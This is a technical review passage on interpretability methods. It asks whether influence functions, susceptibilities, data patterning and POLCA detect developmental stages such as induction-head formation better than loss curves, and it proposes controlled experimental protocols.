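Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), an independent group, did include random controls in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They used a classical influence function with an approximate Hessian, restricted to the weights of one attention head, to rank training samples by their effect on an induction head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads emerge. Leaving out the highest-ranked samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form faster. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. The scores eventually reached similar levels either way, so the samples changed the speed of formation more than the final result.

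Chen and colleagues seem to contradict Lee and colleagues on timing. In one experiment, they replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from other parts of training, from as early as step 1,000 to as late as step 2,000. All of these replacements worked better than random ones. They conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation, and that influential samples speed it up.

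But they varied where the samples came from and always used them at the same point in training, whereas Lee and colleagues varied when the network received the extra training. Both findings can be true if the same kind of text is useful throughout training but affects the network differently at different times. The harm that Lee and colleagues saw in early windows is harder to explain by simple accumulation. Applying the random control to those windows would help to settle this.

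### Patterning

In January 2026, Wang and Murfet proposed a way to calculate which data to change. Instead of using susceptibilities to predict a response, patterning starts from the response one wants and works backwards to the data. To first order, the two are related by

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in the weight of each token and dμ lists the resulting changes in each head's average loss rise. Here χ has a row for each head and a column for each token, so it is the response matrix turned on its side. (Wang and Murfet leave out the factor nβ.) The data change for a chosen target is then

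dh = χ† dμ_target

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. It gives the smallest change in the data, measured by the sum of squares, that produces the target. If no change can produce the target exactly, it gives the smallest of those that come closest.

For example, suppose a circuit head has a susceptibility of 1.2 for word endings and 0.8 for induction patterns, and another head has the reverse. To lower the circuit head's value by 0.04 and raise the other's by 0.04, we add 0.1 to the weight of induction patterns and subtract 0.1 from the weight of word endings. The circuit head then changes by 0.8 × 0.1 − 1.2 × 0.1 = −0.04. Raising both heads by 0.04 requires adding only 0.02 to each weight. Moving them in opposite directions requires weight changes five times as large because the two heads respond so similarly.

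This also makes the calculation sensitive to error. If noise made the two heads look more alike than they are, with values of 1.1 and 0.9, the formula would double the change in the data. This is a problem for weak patterns such as the contrast between the circuit and the other heads.

#### Speeding up and suppressing the circuit

Wang and Murfet used the second principal component of the response matrix, which contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads. When the target is a single component, the formula changes each token's weight in proportion to its score on that component, but they applied a simpler rule. Tokens scoring below −2, which are mostly induction patterns, received a new weight of 0, 2 or 4. Tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight varied linearly in between. The experiment therefore tests whether the component identifies the right tokens, but not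 whether the formula predicts the size of the effect.

They trained four models at each setting, including a baseline setting where every token had a weight of 1. To save computation, they measured susceptibilities for only about 4,000 steps' worth of text and trained on that text repeatedly, for up to about 20,000 steps.

| Weight on the strongest induction tokens | Induction heads | Second component's share of variance (one model each) |
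|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | form earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | form earlier, with higher scores; often three | 2.16% |

The heads' induction scores and previous-token scores changed in the predicted direction, and neither score depends on susceptibilities. The component's share of the variance is a less useful measure of the circuit, because it drops when the circuit is missing but doesn't grow when there are more induction heads.

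The interventions had side effects. Removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and left delimiters. All three reweighted settings ended with a higher loss on ordinary text than the baseline, and the loss was highest at a weight of 0.

The only control is the unweighted baseline, so it is unclear how much the susceptibilities contributed. The tokens with the most negative scores tend to be rare terms on their second appearance, which a simple text search could find. Anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect fewer induction heads in a network that gets no training on such tokens. A fair comparison would give the same weights to repeated rare pairs found by text search. This comparison matters because the susceptibility measurements took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the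 model.

The experiment also doesn't test timing. The token weights applied from the first step, and they came from a model that had already finished training. Wang and Murfet suggest that future versions could adjust the data during training, or only in short critical periods. Targeting those periods would require knowing when they occur.

#### Changing the text by hand

Wang and Murfet also tested the separate group of spacing tokens in the maps of the 3-million-parameter transformer. They replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space and trained a new model. The group lost its shape, and its tokens spread over another part of the map. They then turned half of all closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50. A model trained on this text developed a new group, ordered by the number of preceding brackets.

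These changes are a good test of whether the map reflects the training data, although they were not chosen using a susceptibility formula. Creating a new group is stronger evidence than destroying an existing one, because many kinds of damage could destroy a group. But as with the spaces, the order could reflect growing confidence rather than counting.

### When the effect is right but the explanation is wrong

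Wang and Murfet's other main experiment shows why it isn't enough to check the final result. They trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't correctly nested, such as ")(", so a network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing the network on the omitted sequences shows which method it learned.

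The researchers used susceptibilities to look for training sequences that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other, which in theory should make the first solution less likely. They then trained 100 models on the original data and 100 on each of two modified versions.

The first version added sequences that are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses. As predicted, these raised the LLC of the nesting solution and hardly affected that of the counting solution. All 100 models learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell from 31% to 0.4%.

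The second version was supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and it fell further for nesting. The researchers got the outcome they wanted, with more models learning nesting and average accuracy rising to 49.7%, but not for the reason they had predicted. Accuracy alone would not have shown this. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction.

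The same problem arose at a much larger scale when Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Developers use reward models to score another model's answers during training, and this one gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers reweighted its training data and retrained it with five random seeds. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where the worse answer was longer or more formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer was.

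They compared this with reweighting the data by answer length alone. That method overcorrected and did much more damage on a separate benchmark, so the susceptibilities contained useful information beyond length. They also traced one side effect, a 44-point drop on a group of safety questions, to 2,112 training pairs. When they gave those pairs their normal weight and retrained the model, about two thirds of the drop disappeared.

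These controls are better than those in the induction experiments. But the researchers chose the target and strength of the change by trying many settings, so they didn't predict the improvement in advance. They also acknowledge that the changes were far outside the range where the linear theory holds, and that the pseudoinverse can be a poor estimate even when the susceptibilities are accurate. They use the theory as a guide to the direction of the change and tune its size by experiment. They measured susceptibilities only at the end of training, so the study provides no evidence about stages.

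### A protocol for testing a stage

None of these experiments compares windows chosen from different signals. For the induction circuit, such a comparison could work as follows:

1. Train five control runs with different starting weights and data orders. In each, measure the BIF or the susceptibilities, along with the loss, the induction score and K-composition.
2. Before changing any data, write down how each signal chooses a window. The rule might be "the 500 steps in which the curve falls fastest". Also write down the expected effect and what counts as formation, such as the first step at which a head reaches half the control's final induction score.
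3. Use windows on which the signals disagree, because a shared window can't favour either signal. Include one window chosen at random and the last one that closes before the heads form, which tests whether later is simply better.
4. In each window, give extra weight to the same kind of token on which the signal was based. In a separate run, give it to an equal number of other tokens with a similar average loss. Keep the total weight constant in both.
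5. Compare each run with the control that has the same starting weights and data order. If the BIF's window beats a rival's in all five sets, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%.
6. Measure the circuit without using the signal under test. The induction score, the loss on repeated random sequences and the effect of ablating the heads are all suitable. Train long enough to distinguish a delay from a permanent failure.

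Repeating the most important comparison with a factor of 1.5 instead of 4 is also worthwhile, because both signals describe the response to a small change. A factor below 1 should have the opposite effect to a factor above 1.

With four windows, the main comparison takes nine runs for each of the five sets of starting weights, or 45 in total. At the speed of Hoogland and colleagues' training run, a 15,000-step run takes about 1.8 hours on one A100, so all 45 would take about 81 hours. Sampling for the BIF or susceptibilities in the five controls would take additional time.

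If the window chosen from the induction score works as well as the one chosen from the BIF, there is little reason to run the BIF's sampling when studying induction heads. A more useful test would then use a circuit for which nobody has such a score.

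## Whether the signals locate stages better than loss curves

When nobody has described a circuit yet, a researcher who sees a curve bend at step 12,000 has only the curve to judge whether the network reorganized there. Lee and colleagues propose using influence to discover transitions in such cases. Whether this works better than watching the loss depends on how often each signal shows a transition that didn't happen or fails to show one that did.

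A signal can miss a stage, indicate one that doesn't exist, react late, or give different results in runs that differ only in their random seed. One signal is more reliable than another if it fails less often in these ways on the same runs. Lowering a signal's threshold detects more stages but causes more false alarms, while averaging over more checkpoints reduces false alarms but adds delay. A fair comparison therefore sets the thresholds so that every signal has the same rate of false alarms, then compares their missed stages and delays.

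Counting correct detections requires a reference for when the change happened. For induction heads, this could be the first step at which ablating the circuit raises the loss on repeated text by an amount chosen in advance. The induction score and the LLC can't be the reference because both are among the signals being compared. The comparison also has to account for chance matches. If a boundary counts as correct when it lies within 500 steps of the true one, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of ten boundaries placed at random in a 50,000-step run will match any given stage.

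### A rule for declaring a boundary

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a sudden change in a curve f by finding the step t at which its slope changes most:

break = the t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

They describe this as the start of a breakthrough, which is correct for a rising score. For a falling loss, the formula as printed finds the end of the drop. Suppose the loss stays at 1 until step 1,000, falls steadily to 0 by step 2,000 and stays there. With Δ = 100, the expression is −0.1 at step 1,000 and +0.1 at step 2,000, so the formula picks step 2,000. Unless the sign is reversed, the drop appears to start 1,000 steps late.

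The rule also returns a step for every curve, including one that contains only noise, so it can date a change but can't show that one occurred. It is sensitive to noise, too. If each checkpoint's value has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the expression has an error of √6 σ, or about 2.4σ. Subtracting the mean of the five checkpoints before a step from the mean of the five after it reduces the error to 0.63σ, and a sudden jump has the same size under both rules. But the researcher has to wait for the later values, which takes about 500 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps.

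A complete procedure could look like this:

1. Before measuring anything, write down the signal, the groups of tokens, the checkpoints and the rule, including the number of checkpoints it averages.
2. Measure the signal with at least two independent sets of chains, to see how much it varies when the network hasn't changed.
3. Shuffle the labels that assign tokens to groups, recompute the whole curve and apply the rule. Repeat this about 1,000 times to learn how large a change the rule finds when the groups mean nothing.
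4. Declare a boundary only where the real change exceeds both the threshold from the shuffled labels and the variation between sets of chains.
5. Repeat the procedure in runs with other seeds, without adjusting the rule.

Shuffling takes little compute because it reuses the recorded losses. Each shuffled assignment must stay the same at every checkpoint, or the null curves will fluctuate more than the real one. The shuffle should also exchange only tokens that are alike in other respects, such as position. Baker and colleagues found that per-token susceptibilities tend to increase with context length, most steeply in the layer-1 multigram heads. Induction tokens tend to come late in a text because they need an earlier occurrence to copy from. An unrestricted shuffle would compare these late tokens with tokens from all positions, so an effect of position could be mistaken for an effect of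 copying.

Shuffled labels can't replace repeated chains. If a set of draws disturbs the copying mechanism by chance, it shifts the estimates for all the induction tokens together. Shuffling spreads those tokens over all the groups, which hides their shared error and makes the threshold too low. Shuffling also can't reveal a stage that affects every token equally. The LLC has no token labels, so its error bars can come only from chains and seeds.

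For any claim about a given kind of network, each run counts as one independent observation, however many checkpoints it has. If a stage boundary falls at steps 8,100, 8,300, 8,500, 8,700 and 8,900 in five runs, the mean is 8,500, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±390 steps. A sixth run would improve that estimate more than another hundred checkpoints from the first run.

### Ten false alarms in 200 checkpoints

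When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at one checkpoint in twenty on average, so the expected number of false alarms over 200 checkpoints is 10. If the tests were independent, the chance of having none would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 30,000. If each test averages over neighbouring checkpoints, the false alarms cluster, but their expected number is still 10.

Watching many curves makes this worse. Six token classes form 21 pairs, counting each class with itself, so tracking the BIF for every pair takes 4,200 tests, with 210 expected false alarms. A researcher who searches these plots for the most striking change will nearly always find one.

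The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. With 200 checkpoints, a 5% error rate becomes 0.025% per test, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring tests overlap. The shuffled labels give a better threshold. Each shuffle yields one number, the largest change at any checkpoint and in any pair of classes, and the threshold is the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The chance of any false alarm in the whole search is then about 5%, to the extent that the shuffles capture the noise.

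Running a second set of chains also reduces false alarms. If the two sets have independent errors and both must cross the uncorrected threshold at the same checkpoint, the expected number of false alarms falls from 10 to 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5. This doubles the sampling, but it guards against errors that shuffling misses.

### The fair rival

Papers on these signals often compare them with the average loss, which is a weak baseline. Plotting the BIF between induction tokens requires labeling those tokens first, and the same labels can be used to plot the loss on those tokens separately. That loss curve requires one evaluation of the test text at each checkpoint, while the BIF with 800 draws requires 800 evaluations and at least as many gradient steps.

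The labels alone make changes in the loss much easier to detect. If a change affects a share p of the tokens, restricting the loss to those tokens multiplies the change by 1/p but the sampling error by only 1/√p. For a change affecting 1% of tokens, the ratio of change to sampling error is therefore ten times as high. Splitting the loss also removes the trend in the other tokens. Suppose the loss on 1% of tokens drops by 2 nats while the loss on the rest drifts down by 0.02 nats. The average loss falls by about 0.04 nats, half of it from drift, and its curve doesn't distinguish the drop from the drift. A separate curve for the 1% shows the 2-nat drop without the drift.

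| Signal | Prior knowledge needed | Cost at each checkpoint | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | none | one evaluation of the text | changes in few tokens, or changes that cancel |
| Loss on induction tokens | which tokens complete a repeated pattern | one evaluation | a new mechanism that predicts no better than the old one |
| Induction score | where an induction head should attend | one evaluation, recording attention | copying by another route; whether the attention affects the output |
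| LLC | none about the circuit | one set of chains | a rise in one part of the network that a fall elsewhere offsets |
| Refined LLC | which heads and data to examine | one set of chains for each head and data set | changes that appear only when several heads vary together |
| Susceptibility | none for single tokens; groups for averages | one set of chains for each head, plus one for the whole network | opposite responses that cancel; some changes common to all heads |
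| BIF | which samples to compare | one set of chains | which heads changed |

Averaging can hide changes in the newer signals too. On web text, the positive per-token susceptibilities of head 0:0 in the 3-million-parameter transformer add up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000. The head responds strongly to individual tokens, but its susceptibility to the whole data set is close to zero. Baker and colleagues suggest that similar near-exact cancellation explains near-zero susceptibilities in general. A researcher who tracked only data-set susceptibilities could therefore miss a reorganization, just as one who tracked only the average loss could.

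A data-response signal is most useful when it detects a change that no split of the loss can show. Suppose a network first predicts two repeated phrases by separate means and later by one copying mechanism, with a loss of 0.5 nats on each phrase throughout. Small changes in the weights affect the two losses independently at first, but move them together once the network uses the shared mechanism. If each loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the BIF goes from 0 to −0.008 while both loss curves stay flat. The mouse-and-cheese network may be a real example of internal change without a change in performance, since its responses shrank late in training while its behaviour hardly changed. Induction heads are a poor test of this ability because their arrival lowers the loss on repeated tokens.

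Susceptibilities can also help researchers decide how to split the loss. For instance, the map of the response matrix led Wang and colleagues to group spaces by the number of spaces before them. Anyone can then plot the loss at every checkpoint for spaces that follow 1, 10 or 50 others. Measuring the full response matrix at a few checkpoints and tracking the resulting groups with ordinary losses would take far less computation than sampling at all 200 checkpoints.

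### Splitting the loss without labels

Kangaslahti and colleagues look for such groups without sampling a posterior, by grouping tokens whose losses change at the same times. They contrast this bottom-up method with the usual "top-down" one, in which researchers define a skill and then look for sudden changes in it.

Clustering plain loss curves is the obvious way to do this, but it fails when a token depends on several skills. Its loss then falls several times, and the curve may match no other token's. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), therefore splits each token's loss change by direction in weight space:

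1. At regular intervals, find the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply, and add them to a list of mutually perpendicular directions.
2. Between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, compute how far the weights moved along each direction. Multiply this by the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and add a correction for curvature.
3. Add up the results over training. This gives every token one curve for each direction.
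4. For each direction, cluster the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

POLCA was tested on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learns to add three-digit numbers, with 50 directions and with losses on 5,000 output tokens measured every 20 steps. The network has to learn each digit of the answer and how to carry a 1 to the next column. The loss curves for different digits are clearly different, but the curves for tokens that require a carry don't stand out from the others. Splitting the loss by type of data therefore isn't enough to show when the network learns to carry, even for someone who knows which type to look at.

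The table compares clusters from four kinds of curve. A hidden breakthrough is one that comes after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss change split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss change split by direction (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

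The gap between 52% and 97% is large, but comparing the highest share in any cluster favors POLCA, which clusters the tokens again for every direction and so has more chances to produce one pure cluster. If half of all tokens involved a carry, a random cluster of ten would contain at least nine carries about 1% of the time. Shuffling the carry labels would show how much of the 97% could arise by chance. One of the two leading directions also has a cluster with 90% carries, so the skill doesn't appear only in less prominent directions.

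The hidden breakthroughs are harder to interpret. Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average loss rises. For each remaining direction, they also drop the tokens whose loss rises along it, on average 2,361 of the 5,000, so all the remaining curves fall. But a fall along one direction may only offset a rise along another, leaving the network's predictions unchanged. Kangaslahti and colleagues did observe opposing movements, in clusters that move in opposite directions along the same vector. A sharp drop in one projected curve is therefore a reason to examine a checkpoint, but weaker evidence that a stage begins there.

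They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. A description could use up to two parts of speech, drawn from the token and the three before it, and had to cover only 70% of the cluster. Some random groups would probably meet this standard too, and the 22 would be easier to judge if we knew how many. Plain loss curves produced clusters with breakthroughs only very early in training.

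POLCA is a stronger competitor to the BIF than a plain loss curve. It requires no labels and no choice of β or γ, and it follows the path that training took. But it requires curvature calculations and closely spaced checkpoints, which Kangaslahti and colleagues name as the main obstacles to using it on larger models.

### Why being different isn't enough

Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between per-token susceptibilities and ablation effects, and they take this as evidence that the signal is not redundant. They also plotted susceptibilities against the loss on the same tokens for head 0:0 at the end of training, and again found very little correlation.

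A low correlation with the loss shows that a signal doesn't just copy the loss, but it can't establish that the signal contains anything about the network, because random numbers would also have a low correlation. Noise in the signal also lowers the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variance in the estimated susceptibilities were real, a true correlation of 0.5 with the loss would appear as 0.25. The main evidence that susceptibilities are more than noise is that they separated the induction circuit in four training runs.

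The comparison is also between tokens at one checkpoint, while detecting a stage requires comparing checkpoints. Suppose that at step 9,000 the loss on every induction token falls by 1 nat and the susceptibility of every induction token rises by 0.3. Loss and susceptibility could still be uncorrelated across the tokens both before and after that step, even though both change at it and the loss alone would have been enough to find it.

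A more useful test would measure whether susceptibilities improve on a prediction made from the split loss. One could fit one model to predict the step at which the circuit forms using only the loss on repeated tokens, fit a second that also uses the susceptibilities, and compare their errors on runs not used for fitting.

### Jumps that come from the metric or the time axis

A plot can change abruptly even when the network changes gradually, and one reason is the choice of score. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰. As p improves from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.99, this chance rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35% to 90%, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden jump when only perfect answers count.

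*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks on which performance seems to jump as models get larger, and found that models learned these tasks gradually over training, although scores varied a great deal from step to step. So a jump between model sizes is not evidence of a jump during training.

Measuring losses instead of perfect answers removes the first problem for a loss curve, but only partly for the BIF. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison with the induction score, that the covariance between two losses grows with the square of the strength of copying, and that this strength follows a standard S-shaped curve. The covariance then rises from 10% to 90% of its final value in 16% less time than the strength does, but reaches its halfway point later, by a fifth of the strength's rise time. The BIF would therefore make the change in copying look more abrupt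 and later than it is.

A logarithmic time axis can create the same impression. A quantity that grows at a constant rate from step 0 to step 50,000 seems to shoot up at the end when plotted on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 10, because the second half of its growth falls in the last 8% of the axis.

Some rules for finding boundaries give the same result on a linear or logarithmic time axis. The slope against log time equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number t, so both are zero at the same steps. Stage boundaries in the 3-million-parameter transformer that lie exactly where the smoothed LLC curve levels off would therefore be the same on either axis. Boundaries that only require the slope to be close to zero could move, and so could a boundary at the steepest point of a curve. For example, if the growth rate follows a bell curve centered at step 8,500 with a standard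 deviation of 3,000 steps, the steepest point on a logarithmic axis is near step 9,450. A comparison of delays therefore has to use the same axis for every signal.

Control groups provide another answer to the objection. In Pythia-14M, the correlation between repeated tokens jumped while the correlation between unrepeated ones didn't. Both groups had the same metric and axis, so these can't explain the difference, although the squaring effect could still exaggerate how sudden the jump was. A stage also doesn't have to begin abruptly. A gradual change still marks a new period of training if it affects the same data and heads at about the same point in every run.

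### Whether a response belongs to the checkpoint

All these signals rely on the assumption that a checkpoint has a definite response to measure. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) tested a similar assumption by changing the optimizer instead of the data. The study is a single-author preprint about a one-layer transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 97.

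The intervention tripled the weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, for 200 steps. Truong continued training from each of 114 checkpoints three times with this pulse and three times without it. Each pair of runs used identical batches, so they differed only in the pulse. The response was the difference in log test loss between paired runs 500 steps after the checkpoint. Accuracy would have been a poor choice for the reasons above, since it was below 1% at 61% of the checkpoints and above 99% at 14%.

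Truong then asked how much of the variation in responses came from the checkpoint and how much from the random batches that followed it:

ρ = (variance between checkpoints) / (variance between checkpoints + variance between continuations)

After 500 steps, the variance was 0.133 between checkpoints and 0.009 between continuations. This gives ρ = 0.93 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.97), so the response was a highly reproducible property of the checkpoint. But ρ fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, because the variation between continuations grew much faster than the variation between checkpoints. Truong fixed the analysis for this part of the study before training the ten new pairs of runs it used.

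Truong also tested whether measurements of unperturbed checkpoints can predict which ones will respond alike. Truong computed 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, internal representations and optimizer. Within a run, the descriptors helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly than that run's average, even after accounting for the losses and the size of the weights. Truong then used the descriptors to match checkpoints from different runs, and the matched pairs had responses 16.1% closer than pairs matched on the losses and weight size alone.

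That improvement was within the range a control produced. Truong kept the part of each descriptor that was predictable from the losses and weight size, and shuffled the rest between runs. These placebo descriptors typically improved the matching by 12.9%, and 30% of them did at least as well as the real ones. Most of the apparent gain therefore required no information about the checkpoint's state beyond the losses and weight size. However, the test would have missed a weak effect, because it reliably detected an artificial signal only when that signal was nearly eight times as strong as the corresponding component of the real descriptors.

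The figure of 0.93 doesn't carry over to susceptibilities or the BIF, which describe how a local posterior would shift if the data changed. Truong instead perturbed the optimizer, let training continue and measured the performance of the whole network. The modular-addition task also has unusually structured training dynamics. The same method can still be applied to the BIF, with new chains in place of new continuations. If a group's average BIF has a standard deviation of 0.05 between checkpoints, after removing sampling error, and 0.02 between sets of chains, then ρ = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0004) = 0.86. A value near 0.5 would mean that noise contributes about as much to the curve's variance as changes in the network do.

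The failed matching suggests that a measure can track a run's progress without being comparable between runs. A threshold rule such as "a stage begins when the BIF falls below −0.1" may therefore work throughout one run and mean something else in the next. Rules based on the shape of each curve are safer, but they too need testing on new seeds. Truong's placebo also offers a way to test the BIF against the split loss. The test would keep the part of the BIF curve that the losses predict, shuffle the remainder between runs, and check whether the real remainder locates boundaries better than the shuffled one.

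### A head-to-head test

Published comparisons mostly address related questions, not whether the signals locate stages better than loss curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues compare several loss-splitting methods with each other. Lee and colleagues compare the timing of the BIF and the induction score, and Baker and colleagues compare susceptibilities with losses at the end of training. Deciding which signal detects stages best would require applying all of them to the same runs and counting missed stages, false alarms and steps of delay.

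Comparing the signals with loss curves requires knowing when a stage begins, and controlling the data can supply much of that information. Wang and Murfet found that almost no induction heads form when the strongest induction tokens have zero weight. One could train ten networks this way and restore the weight in five of them, at a different step in each. Any alarm for the induction group before the restoration would be false, and the delay would be the time from the restoration to the first alarm after it. The other five networks, where the weight stays at zero, would show how many false alarms each signal gives over a whole run. Setting the thresholds so that every signal gives the same number of false alarms on these five, then comparing delays on the rest, would prevent a signal from winning merely because its threshold is low.

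The design should include the loss on repeated tokens, POLCA and the induction score alongside the LLC, the susceptibilities and the BIF. Some researchers should analyse the runs without knowing which tokens lost their weight. They cannot then use the loss on repeated tokens, so the test shows whether the response matrix or POLCA can find the group that changed.
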